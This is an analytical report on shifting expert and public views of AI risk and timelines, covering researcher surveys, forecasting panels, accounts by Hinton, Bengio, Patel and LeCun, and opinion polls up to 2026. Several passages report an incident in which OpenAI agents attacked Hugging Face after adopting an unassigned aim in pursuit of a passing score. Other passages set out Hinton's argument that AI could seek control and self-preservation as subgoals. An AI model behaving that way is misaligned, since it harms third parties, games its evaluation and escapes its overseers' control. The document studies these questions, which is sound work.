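The AI Impacts surveys are *repeated cross-sections*, which put the same question to a new sample each time. They can show that a group's opinion has changed, but not how many people changed their minds. Suppose half of the 2023 respondents belonged to the population surveyed in 2022, and 48% of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If only 28% of the newcomers did so, the overall share would drop from 48% to 38% without anybody having changed their mind.

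A change in who took part could explain the fall, because AI Impacts widened its definition of an expert from people who had published at two venues to people who had published at six. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Seniority also had little effect on answers about the danger. A change in who took part is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall. A change in who wanted to take part is harder to rule out, since the dangers of AI were constantly in the news by October 2023.

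A bias that stays the same from year to year is less of a problem. If objectors were equally likely to skip each survey, both figures would be too high, but the direction of the change would probably still be right.

Other samples of experts have given different answers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Their question was not identical to the one asked in 2016 and 2022, and their sample included people who had also answered in 2016, so the lower figure is weak evidence that concern fell and then recovered. In a 2022 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of computational linguistics researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science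 professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic.

All these people are experts in building or studying AI, which helps them judge what the technology can do. But forecasting is a separate skill, and the danger also depends on what governments and companies do. Only about 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

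### Forecasting sites and panels after 2023

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time, so their forecasts can respond to a new model within days. Grace and colleagues report that the users' median date for general human-level AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Two figures taken about two years apart cannot show how much any one release contributed to the change. The people who forecast on such a site may also change as the subject becomes popular.

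The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, started a more controlled project in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Because the Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can tell whether results shift because people changed their minds or because the sample changed.

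Panel surveys can still have problems of wording. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave members three scenarios for AI progress and asked them to predict how many panellists would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. The Institute at first treated the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected that someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario without giving that scenario a 23% chance. The Institute corrected its report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the scenario labelled "slow" involved very fast progress, which could have biased people's answers towards high expectations.

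In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists estimated when AI would outperform even professionals at the 90th percentile of skill in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert estimated 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Experts' timelines have not necessarily lengthened since 2023, even though the Institute's estimate of 2050 is later than AI Impacts' 2047, because the two surveys asked different people about different milestones. The Institute also collected its answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and that autumn's mathematical results.

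### Past forecasts against what happened

Forecasts of capability can be checked sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
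| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: 4% of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

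The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' fourth survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents. In the 2023 survey, the expected date for such a problem had been 2050, 27 years away, so another year of progress had not brought it closer. The Institute's panel did better in 2025 but was still cautious, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

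Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The panel's experts also underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025.

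These errors are related, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he did not know whether the faster pace would last. It did, which made many of the forecasts wrong at once.

Forecasters sometimes expect too much as well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that an earlier group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. Todd, like most others, was right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. He thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

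The record is a good reason to distrust the late dates in the older surveys, but a much weaker reason to distrust the 5% estimate of conditional risk. A researcher who was wrong by decades about mathematics may also have been wrong about that risk, though Todd's comparison doesn't test this or indicate whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, revised its timelines three times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The length of tasks AI could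 handle was growing faster than they had expected, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Before this revision, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point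 before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The revision depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, if AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, it would speed up progress by only about a quarter, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. The forecasters also work together and share a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. On the other hand, Todd cites their estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several other people who shortened their timelines after METR's report, and many who remained sceptical.

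All of these revisions are to forecasts of capability, and the group did not base its new dates on any evidence about whether such AI would be safe.

Judgements of danger from 2026 are fewer and concern smaller disasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the experts' figure. If both groups' views are typical, superforecasters expect serious accidents at least as much as experts do, but think it much less likely that AI will kill everyone.

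*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The newer figure suggests that researchers have become more cautious, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a person can support a slowdown while expecting AI to go well.

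## Experts who explained why they changed their minds, or did not

The AI Impacts surveys recorded a 13-year change in when researchers expected machines to beat people at every task, but not what caused it. Several well-known figures have explained in essays and interviews why they changed their minds. Like medical case reports, which each describe one patient in detail, these accounts can show what sometimes changes a person's mind, but not how often it does.

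The cases are not typical either. The press is much more likely to report on a pioneer who turns against his own technology than on one whose views stay the same, and people who have not changed their minds have less reason to write about it. There would therefore be more stories of sudden alarm than of steady calm even if most experts had stayed calm.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), an interview from the week he left Google, he said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the machines he was building. He had worried about autonomous weapons and fake news but had "kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe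 out humanity.

Hinton said he was shocked that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and that this made him think digital intelligence might simply be better than the biological kind. His main reason was that machines can share what they learn. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his explanation at a conference that month. A person who has learned quantum mechanics can teach it to others only slowly and painfully, but when one copy of a network learns something, all the others can have it too.

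To explain why machines that overtook people might also harm them, Hinton relied on *subgoals*, the intermediate aims that a system sets itself on the way to its main goal. He expects people to let AI systems choose their own subgoals because this makes the systems more efficient, and he thinks the systems will soon learn that more control helps with almost any goal. He also thinks AI systems may compete as species do, so that those that make the most copies of themselves replace the rest, whether or not they are kind to people. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

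The argument about subgoals does not depend on PaLM. Other writers had made it years earlier, and a model's ability to explain jokes is evidence that machines are becoming cleverer, not that they will seek control. Hinton later described his mistake as one of timing. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and wished he had worried sooner. He had hardly considered the danger until superintelligence seemed close, so he was not raising an earlier, low estimate of it.

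Hinton's accounts of why he changed his mind vary in emphasis. In a University of Toronto summary, the causes are the rapid progress of models such as ChatGPT and PaLM and the advantages of copying. In a later conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the idea that digital intelligence might be better than the brain's analogue kind made him nervous in early 2023. These accounts are compatible, but Google had published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022. Either that evidence took months to affect him, or he came to describe the joke as the cause in hindsight because it makes a good story.

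Hinton told The Spectator that his reasons for leaving Google were complicated: he was 75 and found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google credibly from outside, and he did not want to censor himself. A year later, in an interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said he had left because he was old and had used the opportunity to warn people. Fortune (2023) gave a simpler account, that he resigned specifically to share his concerns.

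It has been harder to establish how dangerous Hinton thinks AI is. In March 2023 he would say only that extinction was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In May he spoke of "a significant chance" but declined to give a number. He then offered 50%, using the same rule that Alexander cited against Cowen, which is to say 50% when you know almost nothing, so the figure is not an estimate of the danger.

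He has since given more definite figures. In the Nobel interview he guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI becoming smarter than people within five to 20 years, then remembered that this guess was a year old and changed it to four to 19, which left the predicted dates the same. In the Edinburgh interview he called keeping superintelligent AI under control "improbable, but maybe possible". Together, these answers imply a chance of more than 25% that people lose control within about 20 years. In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The two figures roughly agree if some losses of control would not cause catastrophic harm.

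The events of 2026 have not visibly changed his view. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning in September that AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, the mechanism he had described in 2023. In November, Kennedy asked him whether AI might exterminate humanity, and he again said there was "a significant chance" (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). His probability estimate could have changed a lot and still fit that phrase, but he did not report a change.

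### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's change of mind was more clearly about timing. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he said he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He attributed the change to recent advances in systems such as ChatGPT.

He also explained why an earlier date makes AI more dangerous. If human-level AI came in as little as five years, scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably not have time to prepare. This is a sound reason to raise estimates of the conditional risk, even if controlling AI looks no harder than before.

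In a blog post the following month, Bengio wrote about how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm. This difficulty may help explain why some were slow to worry, but it is not evidence that the worry is correct. Sceptics can also offer a psychological explanation for why researchers speak out, which is that warning of extinction brings them attention.

### Dwarkesh Patel and the lesson of mathematics

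Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. He had earlier given a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to a summary of his appearance on the Limitless Podcast. As late as early 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

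The speed of progress in mathematics influenced him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

Patel argues that the same abilities will matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they often value a new theory more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. Present systems have plenty of persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, which are very useful in that kind of work. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which researchers published in 2017. A friend of his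 who works in AI thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer about mathematics, but the comparison with AI research is weaker, because a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing a new training method on a large model can take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

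Patel therefore also cites evidence from inside the companies. Besides METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, he points to Anthropic's report that by August its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer, although this spending doesn't measure how much they gained from the agents.

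Patel kept some of his earlier views. For a year and a half he had argued that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he changed his mind about how much AI can do without those abilities. His reasons all concern how soon superintelligence will come, so someone could accept them all and still expect it to be safe.

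### Experts who held their position

LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio and was not alarmed. In an October 2024 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." and said the best models were less intelligent than a house cat. He has long argued that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that human-level AI will need a different design. He expects its builders to give it objectives and guardrails that keep it under control.

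The claim about cats is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, but it holds up better for physical tasks. In November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil was still only predicting that robots would be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed the following year, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

LeCun argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody gives it one, and this argument does not depend on how clever present models are. In the Edinburgh interview, Hinton answered that somebody will. He said that a robot that moves around must avoid damage to be useful, so its makers will have to build in some self-preservation. He sees this as the start of a slippery path towards the robot having desires of its own. The two men therefore disagree about whether engineers can build a useful agent without giving it dangerous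 aims.

The attack on Hugging Face supports Hinton on one point. Hundreds of agents adopted an aim that nobody had given them, because it seemed to help with their task. But their goal was a passing score, not survival or power. LeCun could also reply that the agents were language models, which he does not expect to lead to human-level AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and expect ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep people in charge. Patel's argument is partly a challenge to this view, since AI companies adopt their own tools within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also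 mostly running a prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release, so slow adoption elsewhere would not have prevented the attack.

Some experts' refusals to change their minds are weaker evidence than others. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". Huang's company sells the hardware AI runs on, and whether a prediction hurts people does not affect whether it is true.

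Erdil expects slower progress than Patel does, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo, who debated him on Patel's podcast, puts it above 50%. Both thought the difference mattered little in practice, because a 20% chance is already high enough that societies need a plan. They also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people, and how much it matters that present systems mostly seem nice. More accurate dates would not resolve that disagreement, which bears directly on the danger.

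### A sceptic who accepts the direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes a position between Patel and the sceptics. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", which predicts that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams doubts all three predictions but takes them seriously. He calls this attitude responsible scepticism and counts Narayanan among those who share it.

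A responsible sceptic, as Williams uses the term, accepts what AI can already do. He notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. He also concedes that believers in rapid progress have a better forecasting record than many of their critics. A scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

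One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so the claim that AI will bring the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a reasonable starting point, but it relies on how rarely similar things have happened, and it is a weaker argument after a year in which AI solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics. Williams thinks that no argument for scepticism is conclusive. In his view, the best ones show only that change will be slower and more uneven than the believers expect, not that they are wrong about where AI is heading. He concludes that the possibility that they are right should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

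However, none of the three predictions is that AI will be catastrophic. A person could accept them all and expect a golden age, or reject them all and fear that AI will slowly weaken institutions until they fail. When Williams says that the believers are right about the direction, he means the direction of AI's capabilities.

### Which reasons concern the danger

The reasons in these accounts fall into four groups, and most of them concern timing.

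| Reason | Who gives it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The date moved closer | Hinton, Bengio, Patel | Timing. It affects the conditional risk only if less time to prepare makes a catastrophe more likely. |
| The systems proved different in kind | Hinton, because copies can share what they learn | Both. Machines may overtake people sooner, and people may find them harder to outwit. |
| Control looks hard | Hinton, because of subgoals | Danger |
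| Other people's judgement carried weight | Patel, who debated the question for months; Williams, who cites AI pioneers and successful forecasters | Mostly timing, since that is what those people were judging |

Hinton's argument about subgoals is the reason that bears most directly on the danger, and the one that new capabilities changed least. It would have been equally strong or weak if PaLM had never explained a joke. Sudden advances mainly gave people a reason to think about arguments they could have considered before.

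Relying on other people's judgement is sensible when they know more, but it can make agreement look stronger than it is. If ten researchers start to worry because Hinton did, their worry adds little evidence to his. Hinton says he is very good at ignoring what other people say. He thinks being an unbeliever at a Christian school from the age of seven helped him keep working on neural networks when almost everyone in computer science dismissed them. He was right about neural networks, but so was LeCun, who is equally willing to disagree with his colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion about the danger.

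### From private worry to public warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Smithsonian Magazine reported that about 1,400 people in technology, including Elon Musk, had signed it early on, and Brown reported more than 27,000 signatories some weeks later. Bengio signed, but Hinton did not. He told The Spectator that there was no chance of a pause, because China would not stop if Western companies did.

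The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so we can't tell from a signature which of these the signer feared. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was much more specific, because it concerned extinction. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and LeCun did not. But it gave no probability, so people who put the danger at anything from 1% to 90% could consistently sign it.

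The warnings of September 2026 came from people inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reported this without naming him. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on the day he resigned, so people who became more worried that week may find it hard to say which event was responsible.

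The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. The two opinions are consistent because the danger he has in mind would come from later systems. He had worked on this danger for years, so his estimate is not evidence that the events of 2026 changed his mind.

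In his November interview with Kennedy, Hinton said that such people can either join the company that worries most about safety and hope it gets there first, or try to slow everyone down. He favours slowing down. Coxon and Hubinger both take the possibility of extinction seriously, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed.

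## Opinion polls before and after ChatGPT

Few members of the public publish their reasons for worrying about AI, so the main evidence on how their views have changed comes from opinion polls. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. They warn that the answers depend heavily on how pollsters word a question, whom they ask and when. They also found too few good studies that track opinion over time, and Our World in Data says long-run, comparable data on AI is rare. If a 2021 poll and a 2023 poll word a question differently, readers cannot tell whether opinion changed or the wording affected the answers.

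### What Britons think could end humanity

The polling company YouGov has several times given Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose up to three that they think are most likely. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in May 2023. Even if each survey had only 1,000 respondents, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points, so the rise from 7% to 17% was almost certainly real.

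AI was the only cause on the list that gained over those 15 months. Russia invaded Ukraine during the same period, but if the public had just become gloomier, people would probably have chosen other causes more often too. AI still ranked far below nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

However, the share of Britons who thought extinction likely within their lifetime stayed at around 10%. People can change their minds about its most likely cause without thinking extinction itself much more likely. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 1%, with AI contributing 0.05 percentage points. If they decide that AI is five times as dangerous as they had thought, its contribution rises to 0.25 points and the total to 1.2%. AI may now be among the three causes they consider most likely, but they would still call extinction unlikely.

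YouGov also asked whether the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Before ChatGPT, support rose by about three points a year, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022. It then rose 20 points in 15 months, to 64% in 2023, compared with the roughly four points expected at the earlier pace.

YouGov published the 2023 results shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction made headlines and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it. Some of the increase may have been a brief reaction to that news. Only a later survey with the same list could show whether the increase lasted.

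### Concern in the United States levelled off

The Pew Research Center has the longest run of comparable American figures. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

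| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Pew carried out the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and found almost no change in concern about AI from the year before. Concern then rose 14 percentage points by the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI has improved greatly.

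Although the total was steady, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026. These changes are probably not due to chance, because they are large and built up over several surveys. A change of a few points in one age group could be, since each group is only a fraction of the 3,488 people Pew questioned in 2026.

Some of the rise among under-30s may come from new people entering the age group. Adults aged 18 to 22 in 2026, about five-twelfths of the group, were under 18 when Pew first asked the question in 2021. If they have always been warier of AI than people a few years older, the group's figure would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

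Pew finished the 2026 survey on 28 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it did not measure how people reacted to that incident or to the events of the autumn.

### Two studies on either side of the release

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI and its possible rights, surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a separate sample of 1,169 between April and June 2023. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Concern over AI increasing since emergence of ChatGPT*, the Institute found that people saw AI as more of a threat in 2023. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the article doesn't give its size. People also expected AI with feelings to arrive sooner, and more of them wanted to ban technology that might lead to it.

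The sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena, both at Stony Brook University in New York State, surveyed two samples of nearly 500 Americans about AGI, one in March 2021 and the other in April 2023. The university's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that the 2023 sample believed more strongly that AGI was achievable. Both samples weakly favoured building it, and Jones and Skiena found no significant change in that view.

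This resembles the result of the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without giving a higher median probability of disaster. But "should anyone build it" is a question about benefits as well as dangers, and with samples of 500, a change of less than about six points on a yes-or-no question could easily go undetected.

A more serious problem is that Jones and Skiena had to change how they recruited respondents. They used Google Surveys in 2021, but Google closed it in late 2022, so they recruited the 2023 sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Prolific users may know more about technology than the people Google reached. If so, the 2023 sample might have thought AGI more achievable even if nobody's opinion had changed. It is harder to tell whether the switch also hid a change in opinion about building AGI.

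Both studies compare only two dates, so they can detect a rise but not show whether it continued.

### Fears that faded and came back

American polls that asked about AI several times after ChatGPT's release gave less steady results than Pew's. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI ...* (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question in November 2023, the share was 43%. MarketingProfs reports that it had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults around the end of November 2024.

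The ten-point fall is about three times as large as chance would normally produce with samples of these sizes. The question's context may have affected the answers, though, since in April 2023 the question followed two others in a short YouGov poll. A later YouGov poll found that concern about extinction had risen again since March 2025.

The polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, found a similar dip in the share of people who said AI does more harm than good. The share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which supports Pew's finding that the young have become much more negative.

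Quinnipiac University asks a narrower question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% thought so in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. Six months later the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Question | Figures | Course |
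|---|---|---|
| AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, Britain) | 5% (2016), 7% (2022), 17% (2023) | Rose sharply |
| Extinction is likely in my lifetime (YouGov, Britain) | 9–11% (2022 and 2023) | Did not rise |
| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park, US) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 52% (2026) | Rose, then levelled off |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, US) | 46% and 43% (2023), 36% (2024), higher again in 2025 | Fell, then partly or wholly recovered |
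| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, US) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Fell, then returned to its old level |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll, US) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | Rose, then levelled off |

Concern about AI has not risen with every improvement in the technology. Worry about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, while companies steadily released better models. This may be because worry follows news coverage more closely than the hazard itself, as Kasperson and colleagues proposed. People may also have grown used to a technology that had not yet done most of them any obvious harm.

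### Attention and concern

Public attention to AI rose before public concern did. Miyazaki and colleagues, who counted posts about particular AI tools, also took a random tenth of Twitter's English-language posts from May 2020 to April 2023 and selected those with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. The number of people using these hashtags each week was steady until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern. But Pew found almost no increase in concern that month.

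Miyazaki and colleagues sorted the posts into six topics, none of which was about danger: business, AI models, data science, robotics, art, and cryptocurrencies. The cryptocurrency topic grew most after the release, though it has little to do with ChatGPT. Words such as "memecoins" and "binance" (a cryptocurrency exchange) replaced words like "datascience" and "bigdata" as typical of posts about AI. The researchers suspect that people promoting cryptocurrencies added the hashtag to get a share of the attention.

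A program rated each post as positive, neutral or negative, and the average rating rose in early 2023, mainly because of posts about cryptocurrencies. The tone of posts on other topics did not shift abruptly, so the higher average does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT made people more enthusiastic about AI.

In a second test, Miyazaki and colleagues tracked 3,000 users for 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool, a program that produces text, images or code. The users posted more about AI in general afterwards, but the tone of their posts did not change.

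The results show that attention can multiply without a matching change in tone. People may still have been worried, because tone is a poor measure of worry. Someone who calls a new chatbot astonishing may also find it frightening, but the program would probably rate the post as positive. The data also end before the public statement on extinction in May 2023.

Americans' concern about AI has grown along with their use of it, which would be surprising if people feared it mainly because it was unfamiliar. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared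 with 36% of all adults. On Twitter, by contrast, Miyazaki and colleagues found that people in occupations more exposed to AI tended to write about it more positively. Neither of these last two comparisons shows how familiarity affects opinion, because concern may lead people to read about AI and enthusiasm may lead them to post about it.

### How wording changes the level

The share of people who appear to fear extinction from AI varies widely with the question asked. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 Britons to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents had no list to choose from, and only 9% mentioned AI. By contrast, YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

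| What pollsters asked | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which three things are most likely to cause extinction? (no list) | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Which of these causes are most likely? (choose up to three) | Britain, 2023 | 17% chose AI |
| Are you concerned that AI *will cause* the end of the human race? | US, late 2024 | 36% |
| Are you concerned that future AI *could potentially threaten* human survival? | US, September 2026 | 73% |
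| Are you concerned that AI *could pose a threat* to humanity? | Britain, December 2025 | 75% |

The polls were taken in different years and in two countries, which may explain some of the differences, but the change in wording from "will cause" to "could" probably explains a lot. A person who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity can reasonably be concerned that it *could* do so without being concerned that it *will*.

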